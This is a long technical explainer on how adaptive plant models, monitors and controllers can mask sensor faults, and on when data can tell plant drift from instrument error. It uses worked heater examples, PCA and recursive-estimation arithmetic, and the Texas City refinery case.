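# Telling a Drifted Plant from a Faulty Sensor When the Model Keeps Learning

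## Plants, sensors and models that keep learning

A process plant turns raw materials and energy into products such as fuels, chemicals, medicines or clean water. Operators can rarely look inside a pipe or a reactor, so they rely on instruments to run the plant. Increasingly, they also use models fitted to the plant's data to predict what the instruments should read. If a reading differs from the prediction, the equipment may have changed or the instrument may be faulty. Many of these models update as new data arrive. Updating keeps them accurate as equipment ages, but it also lets readings from a faulty instrument alter the model.

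### Measurement and control

Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023) describe the usual layout of a plant in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*. Reactors, separators and mixers change the material's composition, while heat exchangers, compressors and pumps change its temperature, pressure, level and flow. A slow upper control layer sets economic operating points for the plant, and faster layers beneath it hold individual temperatures and flows at those values.

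A plant holds its conditions steady mostly through feedback loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a quantity, and a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and adjusts a valve, pump or blower to close the gap. In *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors*, Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues (2025) simulated a Romanian wastewater plant with two such loops, one of which keeps dissolved oxygen in a treatment tank at 2 milligrams per litre by changing the air flow.

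A loop of this kind does not check its own sensor. If the oxygen sensor reads too low, the controller blows in more air than the tank needs. A US patent, *Method and apparatus for detecting and identifying faulty sensors in a process*, justifies automatic sensor checks on the grounds that the controller may drive the process into an undesirable or harmful state before anyone notices the failure.

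### Soft sensors, residuals and alarms

Some quantities are too slow or too expensive to measure continuously. *Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data* (Wang and Chiang, 2019) describes a Dow plant where the laboratory measured the impurity of a distilled product once every 12 hours. The plant also had a soft sensor, a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from ones that are easy to measure. It estimated the impurity every hour from nine process variables, including temperatures and pressures. It used partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first compresses many correlated inputs into a few combined ones.

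A monitoring model uses similar arithmetic to predict a quantity that an instrument already measures, so that operators can check the instrument and the equipment against the prediction. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value. If a thermometer reads 58 °C and the model predicts 60 °C, the residual is −2 °C.

Residuals are never exactly zero, because every instrument is a little noisy and every model a little wrong. For the simplest alarm, engineers therefore record how widely the residual scatters in normal operation and set a limit beyond that range. Wang and Chiang set their limit at the 99.9% level and smoothed the residual with a two-week moving median so that single bad points would not trigger the alarm. Where a plant has many correlated sensors, engineers often use principal component analysis, which summarises the normal pattern of all the readings in a few combined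 variables. Luca and colleagues use it to track the sum of the squared residuals of all the sensors and Hotelling's T², which measures how far the combined variables have moved from their usual centre.

A plain limit is poor at catching a small shift that persists. Two older charts handle this better, and Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, runs both on the residual of a simple tracking model. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total g. If z(t) is the latest residual in units of its normal spread, then

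g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + z(t) − k),

with an alarm when g exceeds H. A mirror-image total catches downward shifts. Klymenko uses k = 0.5 and H = 8. A residual that sits one unit above zero adds 0.5 per sample and trips the alarm at the seventeenth, whereas a lone spike of five units adds 4.5 and then drains away. The second chart, the exponentially weighted moving average or EWMA, averages past residuals with weights that fade with age; in Klymenko's version the newest residual counts for a tenth.

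How well such alarms work depends heavily on the background signal. Klymenko's full set of detectors caught 96.3% of the events injected into simulated signals, with 0.22 false alarms an hour, but 80.8% on recorded industrial signals, with 3.6 false alarms an hour. An alarm from either chart provides only detection, a sign that something has shifted. Isolation, which means identifying the sensor or the part of the plant responsible, takes further evidence.

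### A heater and the ways its thermometer can fail

Consider a heater in which steam warms a stream of liquid. Let u be the steam flow and y the rise in the liquid's temperature between inlet and outlet, and suppose that

y = θu.

The parameter θ (theta) is the temperature rise in degrees per unit of steam flow. Suppose θ is 2 when the heater is clean, with steam flow measured in kilograms per minute. Then 20 kg of steam a minute raises the liquid by 40 °C, and liquid that enters at a steady 20 °C leaves at 60 °C. As deposits build up on the heating surface (fouling), less of the steam's heat reaches the liquid and θ falls. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out time lags, heat losses and changes in the liquid's flow, but the example keeps the two parts that matter, a parameter that really changes and an outlet thermometer that may be wrong.

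A sensor fault is a difference between what the instrument reports and the true value. The common types look like this on the outlet thermometer:

| Fault | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A constant amount | Always 2 °C low: 58 °C when the liquid is at 60 °C |
| Drift | An amount that grows with time | Correct today, 1 °C low in 20 days, 2 °C low in 40 |
| Wrong gain | A fixed proportion of the true value | 5% low: 57 °C at a true 60 °C, 38 °C at a true 40 °C |
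| Excess noise | Random scatter | 57, 62, 59, 63 °C while the liquid stays at 60 °C |
| Complete failure | No relation to the true value | Stuck at 60 °C whatever the liquid does |

Luca and colleagues simulated all five faults on a nitrogen sensor. They attribute bias to miscalibration, and wrong gain to an incorrectly set calibration slope. They froze the stuck sensor at 0.01 mg per litre, which was also the control loop's set point, so the controller has no error to correct, however far the real concentration moves from the set point.

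Lists of sensor faults vary by author. The patent has four categories and leaves out wrong gain. Klymenko adds saturation, where the reading cannot rise past a ceiling. Fault names can also be inconsistent. *Fault Detection in Axial Deformation Sensors for Hydraulic Turbine Head-Cover Fastening Bolts*, a 2026 paper, describes its bias fault as a constant offset but simulates it by multiplying the reading by a fixed factor, which is a wrong gain in the table's terms.

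Bias and drift can also produce errors of the same size. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of soft sensors with failing inputs, applies a bias of up to three standard deviations at once and increases a drift gradually to the same size over the test window. Drift is the more troublesome of the two on an ageing plant, since fouling also moves the reading a little each day.

### The level transmitter at Texas City

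On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its final report in March 2007. While starting up one unit, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for over three hours while almost none came out. The tower overflowed, and the liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and throughout the late morning it showed the level as high, within range and slowly falling.

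| Time | Transmitter reading | Actual level, as CSB later calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The transmitter was working. It weighed a body hanging in the liquid and converted the weight into a level by assuming a certain liquid density. The body weighs less as the liquid rises around it, but once it is fully submerged, the reading depends only on density. The CSB found that the transmitter was calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. At about 300 °F, the tower's contents were closer to 0.55 times as dense as water, and at that density a fully submerged transmitter reads 78%, as the screen showed. As the furnace heated the tower, the liquid became less dense and the reading fell. The data sheet that technicians should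 have used for the calibration dated from 1975, when the tower was used in a different process with a different feed.

The operator at the control board believed the reading because, in his experience, the level did drop as the tower warmed up. The instrument was wrong, but its reading matched how he expected the plant to behave.

The faulty transmitter was one of many causes. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, and dirt had made the sight glass unreadable for years. The operator had closed the tower's outlet valve, contrary to the written procedure. Staff had reported the transmitter as faulty before the start-up, but supervisors put off the repair. CSB traced the underlying causes to organisational and safety failings at all levels of BP. The case involved no learning model and is relevant here only because it shows how long a wrong reading can pass for a normal one when it stays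 plausible and changes slowly.

### Why fixed models go stale

Plants change even when every instrument works correctly. Heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose activity and moving parts wear. To these causes Himmel and colleagues add equipment modifications and new operating regimes, after which old data no longer describe the plant. In *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019), Urhan and Alakent add changes in raw materials and seasons. They call the result concept drift, the machine-learning term for a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and its output.

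Wang and Chiang took a version of the Dow soft sensor built on data from four years earlier and ran it, unchanged, on the most recent two years of data. After 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, both its residual and its T² had passed their limits. They then let the model adapt whenever T² passed its limit. Each update used the latest 3,000 hours of data to recalculate the means and standard deviations that scale the model's inputs and output, and left the regression coefficients alone. Six updates kept the estimate close to the laboratory's results, although the residual still went slightly over its limit twice. They used the same laboratory measurements to update the model and to judge it, so the agreement shows only that the model followed the laboratory. If the laboratory's instrument had drifted slowly, the updates could have carried that error into the model. A second analyser,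 installed on the plant itself, provides some independent support, because its readings over the later part of the period were generally close to both the model's estimates and the laboratory's results.

Other schemes change more of the model. A moving-window scheme replaces the model each time a new measurement arrives, fitting the new one only to the most recent observations. Urhan and Alakent test this approach on data from several industrial plants. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes two common schedules for retraining, either periodically (daily or weekly) or after a sign of change such as a sustained rise in the residuals. The review *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses* treats such updates as ordinary maintenance, comparable to recalibrating a physical instrument, and notes that they may include changing which input variables the model uses.

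Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, note that plants often freeze a model once they have validated it, because any change to its parameters voids the certification and may spoil behaviour that worked. But if the plant changes, a frozen model keeps giving wrong estimates, and new samples, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days. Meanwhile, the biased estimates reach the controllers, the alarms and the production schedule. Many operators therefore accept an adaptive model, one whose parameters, averages or alarm limits change with the data that arrive during operation.

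Zong and colleagues list sensor drift among the reasons why models degrade, along with feedstock changes and ageing equipment. Their method tries to tell these causes apart, but a simple retraining rule does not. The sustained rise in residuals that triggers retraining in *Slack More, Predict Better* would also trigger an alarm on a CUSUM chart.

### One reading, two opposite responses

Suppose the heater's steam flow is still 20 kg a minute and the model's θ is still 2, but the outlet thermometer now reads 58 °C instead of 60 °C. The residual is then −2 °C.

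Perhaps the heater has fouled and θ has fallen to 1.9. In that case, the thermometer is right and the model is out of date. The proper response is to update θ to 1.9, raise the steam flow to about 21 kg a minute to restore the 40 °C rise, and plan a cleaning. If the operators distrust the thermometer instead, a technician removes a working thermometer, the liquid stays 2 °C too cold, and the alarm is still on when the technician puts it back.

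The heater may instead be as clean as ever, with the thermometer reading 2 °C low. Then θ = 2 is correct, and the proper response is to repair the thermometer and leave the model alone. Updating θ to 1.9 does harm, because the plant then raises the steam to about 21 kg a minute, as before, but the liquid actually leaves at about 62 °C.

Klymenko describes the same consequences for monitoring systems in general, with technicians sent to working sensors and operators reacting to process changes that never happened. He adds a third possible cause that the heater example leaves out. The value can be corrupted between the instrument and the software, in which case the data path needs repair.

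Mistaking plant drift for a sensor fault is easier to discover than the reverse, because a technician who tests the thermometer will find that it works. If the model has instead adjusted to a faulty thermometer, it predicts 58 °C at the old steam flow. That matches the reading, so there is no residual to raise an alarm.

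## How online updating hides a sensor fault

Masking occurs when a model, estimator or controller adjusts to a fault and so shrinks the fault's residual. A short calculation on the simplest adaptive model shows how long a sudden fault stays visible and how slowly a gradual fault must grow to never trigger the alarm.

### A running offset correction

The simplest adaptive model keeps a fixed formula and adds a correction that follows recent readings. For the heater, let y(k) be the measured temperature rise at sample k, f(k) = θu(k) the rise that the formula gives, and c(k) the correction, which starts at zero. At every sample the model computes the residual e(k) and adds a small fraction of it to the correction:

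e(k) = y(k) − f(k) − c(k)

c(k+1) = c(k) + α e(k)

The fraction α is the gain. As the heater fouls and the measured rise falls below 40 °C, the correction c becomes negative and the prediction stays accurate, which is why operators want the correction.

Now let d(k) = y(k) − f(k), the gap between the measurement and the uncorrected formula. Combining the two equations gives

e(k+1) = (1 − α) e(k) + d(k+1) − d(k).

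Only a change in the gap adds to the residual, and each sample removes a fraction α of what earlier changes left. If the gap stays constant, the residual therefore decays to zero, however large the gap is.

If the thermometer suddenly develops a bias b, the gap jumps by b and stays there, so the residual starts at b and shrinks to b(1 − α)^k after k updates. With one sample a minute, α = 0.02, an alarm limit h of 1.5 °C and no noise, a 5 °C bias leaves a residual of 1.52 °C after 59 updates and 1.49 °C after 60. The alarm therefore sounds for 60 samples, or one hour, then stops while the thermometer is still 5 °C wrong. An operator who sees the alarm clear by itself may reasonably conclude that the problem has gone away.

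A slow drift need not trigger the alarm even once. If the thermometer's error grows by r at every sample, each sample adds r to the residual and removes αe from it. The two balance when e = r/α, and the residual climbs towards that value without passing it:

e(k) = (r/α)(1 − (1 − α)^k).

If a sensor's error grows more slowly than αh, the residual never reaches the alarm limit. Here αh is 0.03 °C a minute, or about 43 °C a day, so a thermometer could be more than 40 °C wrong after a day without raising an alarm. Real drifts are far slower. The drift in the earlier fault table, 1 °C in 20 days, leaves a residual of 0.0017 °C, much too small to detect in the noise.

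A CUSUM chart lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a chart with k = 0.5 subtracts 0.25 °C from each residual before adding it to a running total. The total then climbs steadily only if the ramp exceeds 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 °C a minute, or about 7 °C a day.

The other obvious remedy is a smaller gain:

| Gain α, per one-minute sample | How long a 5 °C step keeps the alarm on | Fastest ramp that never alarms |
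|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 minutes | 216 °C a day |
| 0.02 | 1 hour | 43 °C a day |
| 0.001 | 20 hours | 2.2 °C a day |
| 0.00002 | 42 days | 0.04 °C a day |

With the gain in the last row, the drift of 1 °C in 20 days does reach the limit, after about 69 days, when the thermometer reads 3.5 °C low. The alarm would sound on the same day if the thermometer were sound and fouling reduced the heater's temperature rise by 1 °C every 20 days at constant steam flow. The gap is d(k) = p(k) + s(k), where p is the plant's departure from the formula and s is the sensor's error. The residual depends only on this sum, so a ramp in p produces the same residual as an equal ramp in s, at every sample and for every α. Tuning the gain changes how fast a drift must be to trigger an alarm, but it doesn't help identify the cause.

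Many schemes add an update gate, a rule for whether a new sample may change the model. A gate that halts updating during an alarm would keep the 5 °C step visible. It would not help with a ramp slower than αh, because such a ramp never triggers the alarm.

### Squared prediction error and T²

Principal component analysis (PCA) has more parts to update than a single offset, and a fault can enter through each of them. A fixed PCA monitor works as follows. It first scales each reading x by subtracting its normal mean m and dividing by its normal standard deviation s, which gives a vector z with one entry per sensor. From normal data it then computes the correlations between the entries of z and finds the few directions along which the readings vary most. These directions, the principal components, form the columns of a matrix P, and the variance along the i-th of them is λᵢ. For each new sample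 the monitor computes the position along each component, t = Pᵀz, and two statistics:

T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ

SPE = ‖z − Pt‖².

T² is large when the readings move unusually far in a familiar pattern. The squared prediction error (SPE, also written Q) is large when the readings don't fit that pattern.

A current example is the monitor in *OperAItor* (2026), a system in which AI agents respond to faults in a simulated chemical process. The monitor covers 42 variables and was fitted to 3,040 samples taken 30 seconds apart, or about 25 hours of normal operation. Its 23 components account for 95.6% of the variance. It confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its limit for three samples in a row.

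The heater has two readings, steam flow and outlet temperature. Suppose the steam flow varies around 20 kg a minute with a standard deviation of 1 kg, so the true outlet temperature varies around 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the thermometer adds noise of 0.3 °C. The readings then have a correlation of 0.989. PCA keeps one component, in which both readings rise and fall together. SPE is half the squared difference between the scaled readings and averages 0.011. If the thermometer reads 58 °C when the steam flow is 20 kg a minute, SPE jumps to 0.49, about 44 times its average, while T² is 0.25, well below its average of 1. The fault shows up in SPE because it breaks the pattern between the readings without moving them far along it.

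### What recursive and moving-window PCA update

A fixed PCA monitor, like any fixed model, becomes outdated. In *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2000) proposed updating the correlation matrix with each new sample and recalculating the number of components and the alarm limits. They applied the method to rapid thermal annealing, a heating step in chip manufacture. Moving-window PCA instead uses only the latest w samples. In *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA*, Wang, Kruger and Irwin (2005) reduced the computation this requires by updating the old window's results recursively.

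In *Recursive partial least squares algorithms for monitoring complex industrial processes*, Wang, Kruger and Lennox (2003) found that a fixed model raised an unacceptable number of false alarms on the annealing data, while the recursive model eliminated them and still detected the abnormal events. Following a faulty thermometer through the updates in turn shows the drawback of updating.

A recursive monitor typically updates its mean m by replacing it with (1 − α)m + αx. This is the same update as the offset correction, so the gap between the reading and the mean decays in the same way after a step and has the same ceiling, r/α, on a ramp. A moving-window mean shifts by the whole bias within w samples of a step. On a ramp it lags behind the newest reading by about rw/2, so a window of 100 samples hides a drift about as well as a gain of 0.02. In the heater example, once the thermometer's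 mean has moved from 60 °C to 58 °C, a reading of 58 °C equals the mean and SPE returns to normal.

The fault also changes the window's standard deviation, and faster than it shifts the mean. Suppose a fraction q of the window already carries a constant bias b. The window's mean has moved by qb, so a new faulty reading lies (1 − q)b away from it. But the mixture of healthy and faulty readings alone produces a standard deviation of b√(q(1 − q)). Ignoring noise, the new reading therefore lies at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the mean, whatever the size of b. This bound falls to 3 once a tenth of the window is faulty, so a monitor that alarms at three standard deviations must catch the fault before then.

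Wang, Kruger and Lennox show the same inflation in a fault-free simulation. They applied the method of Li and colleagues to a process whose variables varied more and more widely while the relationships between them stayed the same. When the variance rose sharply, SPE fell because the monitor was dividing the readings by a larger number, not because they fit the pattern any better.

Correlations change more slowly. A drifting thermometer moves independently of the steam flow, so the estimated correlation between the two falls. If it falls from 0.989 to 0.9, the model's expected average SPE rises from 0.011 to 0.1, and a deviation that used to stand out becomes ordinary. With many sensors, the drift can add so much variance in its own direction that this direction becomes one of the retained components. The fault then appears in T² instead of SPE, and T² divides it by a variance that the fault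 itself has enlarged. A scheme that also recalculates the number of components can add one to include the drift direction.

The alarm limits can also adapt to a fault. If the limit is the 99th percentile of the last 1,000 SPE values, it lies among the faulty values as soon as more than ten of those samples carry a fault large enough to stand out. Wang, Kruger and Lennox adapt their limits over a moving window and call its length crucial, because too short a window may adapt to behaviour that it should detect, and too long a window may bring the false alarms back. They see a similar dilemma in an older scheme that weights recent data more heavily. Settings that let it follow strong variations in the process may make it insensitive to abnormal ones, and engineers can choose the settings well only if they already know what the abnormal behaviour looks like.

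Newer schemes keep this structure. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) recalculates both the projection and the limit in a moving window, and skips any sample that the current model flags as faulty. This protects the model from abrupt faults. A slow drift can still enter the model, because the monitor tests each sample against a model already updated with slightly less faulty samples.

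### When speed decides what counts as normal

In *An adaptive DISSIM algorithm for statistical process monitoring* (2008), Zhao, Wang and colleagues compare the latest window of data with a reference set, using an index that runs from 0 (same correlations) to 1 (entirely different). If the index exceeds its limit and raises an alarm, they update the reference with recent data and check the same window again. They conclude that the process is faulty if the alarm persists, and that the old model was out of date if it clears.

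They tested the method on a small simulated process. In one run, the mean of an input disturbance rose gradually from 0 to 0.5 over 500 samples. The fixed model's index began to cross its limit after about 200 samples, but updating the model removed the alarms, and they counted the change as normal. In another run, the mean jumped from 0 to 0.5 at once, the updated model raised an alarm, and they counted the change as a fault. Because the two changes differed only in speed, the method would also mistake a faulty sensor for normal plant ageing if the sensor drifted slowly enough.

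Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the updated model may adapt to faulty data if the fault is small and slow, and that telling such a fault from normal change may take process expertise. Yet their list of normal slow changes includes sensor drift, alongside equipment ageing and loss of catalyst activity. *MORA* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in drifting time series, also counts sensor ageing among the ways in which normal conditions evolve, along with seasons, maintenance and upgrades. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid false alarms about the plant. If the aim is also to check the instruments, this approach classifies a sensor fault as normal from the outset.

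### Recursive least squares

An offset correction leaves the heater's θ alone. Recursive least squares updates θ itself, by fitting it to all past data with weights that fade by a factor λ per sample, the forgetting factor. For the heater it amounts to three steps, where θ̂ is the current estimate and V measures its uncertainty:

e = y − θ̂u, with gain K = Vu/(λ + u²V)

θ̂ ← θ̂ + Ke

V ← (1 − Ku)V/λ.

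At a constant steam flow, V settles at a value where Ku = 1 − λ. The next residual is then e − Kue = λe. This matches the offset correction with α = 1 − λ, so a forgetting factor of 0.98 gives the numbers worked out above. But here the fault is absorbed by θ̂ instead of the offset. A thermometer that reads 2 °C low moves θ̂ from 2 to 1.9, just as fouling would. The plant's records then show a loss of heat transfer that never happened, and the maintenance team may schedule a cleaning because of it.

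Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured masking with a close relative of this method in *The Premise Is the Problem*. They took three large forecasting models with frozen parameters and corrected the forecasts with a Kalman filter, a recursive estimator that weighs each new error against its own uncertainty. The filter had its own forgetting factor and learned a slope and an offset for each of 96 steps ahead. They introduced a sustained change into five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic, and the filter absorbed it within 96 steps. A sequential test on the frozen models' errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs with the change, and in none of the 45 matching runs without it. The same test on the corrected errors raised an alarm in none of 45 runs.

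So the evidence was still in the data, but the update had removed it from the errors that the monitor checked. The frozen models' error scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for 2,000 steps. However, the tests used forecasting benchmarks rather than plant instruments, and monitoring the frozen models' errors still failed to detect 17 of the 45 changes within the time allowed. The corrected forecasts were also worse than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons under the two feedback schedules that a deployed system could use.

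A different monitor, which ranked each corrected error against the previous 250, had the opposite problem of too many false alarms. Han and colleagues found that its main variants raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data. Consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their targets, so their errors rise and fall together. The test's guarantee against false alarms assumes no such dependence, which partly explains the result.

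### Fine-tuning a neural network

Neural networks follow the same rule approximately. Let g be the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to its weights. One step of gradient descent on half the squared residual changes the weights by ηeg, where η is the learning rate. At the same input, the prediction then moves by about η‖g‖²e. This multiplies the residual by about 1 − η‖g‖², so the effective gain is α = η‖g‖². For example, if engineers update only the last layer and its 20 inputs have values near 1, a learning rate of 0.001 gives a gain of about 0.02.

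An update made on one input also changes the predictions for other inputs, to the extent that their gradients point the same way. The network can learn a constant sensor bias by changing only the constant term in its output layer, which shifts every prediction equally, so freezing the rest of the network gives little protection. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) compares how updating all layers, the last layer alone, or an ensemble affects predictive accuracy in networks that monitor an industrial process. Accuracy can mislead here because, if the measurements used for comparison come from the faulty sensor, the score improves as the network learns the fault.

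Fault detectors can also adapt without pausing to retrain. *TARD* (2025) continuously adjusts a neural detector, using one strategy for the system's parameters and another for its sensor measurements. This split helps when operators deliberately change the operating conditions, but a drifting thermometer and fouling both change the sensor measurements.

### A state observer that learns nothing

A model can mask a sensor fault even when its parameters stay fixed. A state observer, for example, is a model that runs alongside the plant and estimates its current condition, such as the true temperature, by repeatedly combining its own prediction with the latest reading. A faulty reading can therefore shift the estimate toward the faulty value.

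Suppose an observer on the heater moves its temperature estimate at each sample a tenth of the way towards the value predicted from the steam flow and four tenths of the way towards the thermometer's reading. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the two corrections balance when the estimate is 1.6 °C too low. The residual shrinks from −2 °C to −0.4 °C and stays there. The fault is only partly masked, because the correction from the steam flow keeps the estimate from reaching the thermometer's reading.

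Klymenko's tracking model has no such anchor. It is a Kalman filter built on the assumption that each value is close to the last, and his settings imply a steady gain of about 0.044. A ramp of r per sample therefore leaves a residual of r/0.044. The slowest ramps in his benchmark rose by 0.02 standard deviations of the noise per sample, which gives a residual of about 0.46, just below the 0.5 that his CUSUM chart subtracts. His results fit this arithmetic. Of the 108 events that the detectors missed in simulated signals, 61 triggered no detector at all, and 55 of those were slow: 20 process ramps, 20 changes of operating regime and 15 sensor drifts.

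A more elaborate observer behaves similarly. Cao, Niazi and colleagues (2023), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems*, trained a neural network on fault-free data, froze it and used it in an observer for ten simulated oscillators, five of which had sensors. When a sensor failed outright or jumped by a fixed amount, its residual changed abruptly, which revealed the fault. When they introduced an error smoothly, the observer began to follow the faulty signal, the residual shrank again, and the method could not identify the faulty sensor. Slow onset alone did not cause this failure, because the method detected and isolated both random noise and an oscillation that grew gradually in one sensor, after a short delay. Those errors kept changing too quickly for the observer to follow.

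### A controller that moves the plant

Finally, feedback control of the plant can mask a sensor fault, because the controller acts until the reading matches the set point, whether or not the reading is true. PharmTech (2006) gives the example of a test chamber for medicines, held at 50% relative humidity with alarms at 45% and 55%. If the sensor drifts until it reports 50% when the humidity is 48%, the controller keeps the chamber at 48%. As the drift continues, the chamber leaves its permitted range, but the display still shows 50% and no alarm sounds.

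Yung (1992), in *Signal Processing in Local Sensor Validation*, showed that what remains visible of a sensor fault in the reading depends on the number of integrators in the control loop. An integrator accumulates the error over time and keeps moving the valve until no error is left, so it adjusts the plant much as the offset correction adjusts the model.

| Integrators in the loop | A bias appears in the reading as | A drift appears in the reading as |
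|---|---|---|
| None | A smaller bias | A slower drift |
| One | A brief spike | A small constant offset |
| Two | A brief spike | A brief spike |

In the one-integrator loop that Yung simulated, a sensor drifting by one unit per second leaves a constant offset of 1/121 of a unit. This offset is the drift rate divided by the loop's gain, the same form as r/α. Without an integrator, his loop reduced a bias to an eleventh of its size.

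The controller hides fast symptoms less than slow ones. In the same one-integrator loop, an oscillating fault kept 92% of its amplitude at five cycles per second but only 25% at one cycle per second, because the controller had time to counter the slower swing. A stuck sensor's reading does not respond to the controller at all. Yung concludes that one cannot tell from the reading alone whether a spike came from a momentary glitch, a bias or a drift, and suggests examining the control signals.

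When the heater's thermometer reads 2 °C low, the controller adds steam until the reading returns to 60 °C, so an alarm on the temperature alone does not go off. But a fixed model with θ = 2 predicts 62 °C from 21 kg of steam, and its residual is −2 °C. Including controller outputs in a monitor, as *OperAItor* does, makes this compensation visible. The extra steam alone does not identify a sensor fault, since a fouled heater also needs more steam.

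An adaptive model removes even that trace. Suppose the thermometer drifts low by 1 °C every 20 days while the controller holds its reading at 60 °C and recursive least squares updates θ̂. After 40 days the thermometer still reads 60 °C, but the liquid is at 62 °C. The residual is at most a few thousandths of a degree, and θ̂ has fallen from 2 to about 1.9, as it would if the heater were slowly fouling.

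## When the data can separate plant drift from a sensor fault

Two explanations of a residual are identifiable if the available data can, in principle, distinguish them. The data cannot do this if both explanations predict the same readings under every condition in which the plant has run. Identifiability depends on how the inputs vary, which instruments the plant has, and what engineers know from outside the data.

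### Varying the steam flow

Suppose the heater runs at a steam flow of u = 10. With θ = 2, the liquid should warm by 20 °C, but the thermometer shows a rise of 18 °C. Fouling that lowers θ to 1.8 would explain this, and so would a thermometer bias of −2 °C. A thousand more readings at the same steam flow would not distinguish the two, because both would produce an average measured rise of 18 °C.

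At a steam flow of u = 15, a fouled heater gives 1.8 × 15 = 27 °C and a biased thermometer shows 2 × 15 − 2 = 28 °C. Comparing readings at two steam flows also works when the heater is fouled and the thermometer is biased. If θ is 1.9 and the bias b is −1 °C, the readings are 18 °C at u = 10 and 27.5 °C at u = 15. These readings provide two equations for the two unknowns, θ and b, in y = θu + b.

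Engineers call such variation in the inputs excitation. How much they need depends on the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the steam flow has standard deviation s, the estimate of θ from n independent readings has a standard error of σ/(s√n). With σ = 0.5 °C and s = 1 kg a minute, 100 readings give a standard error of 0.05, small enough to detect a fall of 0.2 in θ. With s = 0.1, the same precision takes 10,000 readings, or about a week at one a minute, and both θ and the bias may change in that time.

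Feedback control tends to remove excitation because it holds the temperature reading steady and changes the steam flow only slowly. A deliberate test signal restores the information. If the operators raise the set point for the temperature rise from 18 °C to 27 °C, a fouled heater needs 15 kg of steam a minute, while a clean heater with the biased thermometer needs 14.5 kg. The test disturbs production and relies on the formula being accurate at both steam flows. A model error of 1 °C at u = 15 could reverse the diagnosis.

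### When more data do not help

Now suppose the instrument measures the temperature rise directly, using a pair of probes at the inlet and outlet, and reads 10% low. On a clean heater it shows 0.9 × 2u = 1.8u. An accurate instrument on a heater fouled to θ = 1.8 also shows 1.8u. Both explanations predict the same reading at every steam flow, so data from that instrument alone cannot distinguish them. A second thermometer can, and so can an energy balance on the steam side, because the heat that the steam gives up determines the true rise without using the suspect instrument.

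An ordinary outlet thermometer that reads 10% low shows 0.9(20 + 2u) when liquid enters at 20 °C. Subtracting the inlet temperature leaves 1.8u − 2, which is also the result of fouling to θ = 1.8 together with a sensor bias of −2 °C. The two explanations give the same readings at every steam flow, but varying the inlet temperature can separate them. If the incoming liquid warms by 10 °C at the same steam flow, the reading rises by 10 °C on a thermometer with a bias and by only 9 °C on one that reads 10% low. This test needs a second instrument, a trustworthy inlet thermometer.

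Castro and de Boer (2020), in *Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, distinguish structural identifiability, which depends on the form of the model, from practical identifiability, which depends on the quality and quantity of the data. Their simplest example is a population x that shrinks at the rate λ₁λ₂x. Multiplying λ₁ by any factor and dividing λ₂ by the same factor leaves the curve unchanged, so only the product can be estimated, even from perfect data. The heater's θ and the instrument's gain are multiplied together in the same way. Castro and de Boer also point out that a good fit does not make the fitted parameters meaningful.

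The simple scaling method checks whether parameters can be rescaled against each other without changing the model's output. Villaverde and Massonis (2021), in *On testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, warn that other exchanges between parameters can also leave the output unchanged, so a model may pass the test and still be unidentifiable. At a constant steam flow, for example, a change in the heater's θ can be offset by adding a constant to the bias.

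Klymenko proves a similar limit for a single signal with no model of its inputs. A step in the true value gives exactly the same distribution of readings as an equal step in the sensor's bias, and the same holds for a slow ramp, as long as the process could move that fast.

That last condition is useful because it brings in a fact from outside the signal. If the true value cannot change by more than ρ per sample, a jump larger than mρ within m samples must come from the instrument or the data path. In Klymenko's two simulated processes, this rule attributed at least 97% of detected bias steps to the instrument when the step was at least five times the noise's standard deviation, but only 24% and 12% when it was twice the standard deviation. In the main benchmark, removing the rule reduced the share of bias steps attributed to the instrument from 99.1% to zero. The rule depends on knowing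 ρ. In recorded industrial signals, the background sometimes moved faster than the declared limit, and the method misattributed 24 of 112 detected process shifts to the instrument.

A speed limit does not help with slow drift. Using one signal, Klymenko's method attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the sensor and 176 to the process. With a second signal that measured the process's rate of change, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. In a tank, flow meters on the inlet and outlet could supply such a signal. Adding up the rates over time gives a second estimate of the level. If the level sensor drifts, the gap between its reading and this estimate grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. But a constant error in the rate signal would also produce a steadily growing gap. Klymenko's simulated rate signal had noise but no such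 error, so the result is close to a best case.

### How many unknowns a linear model can estimate

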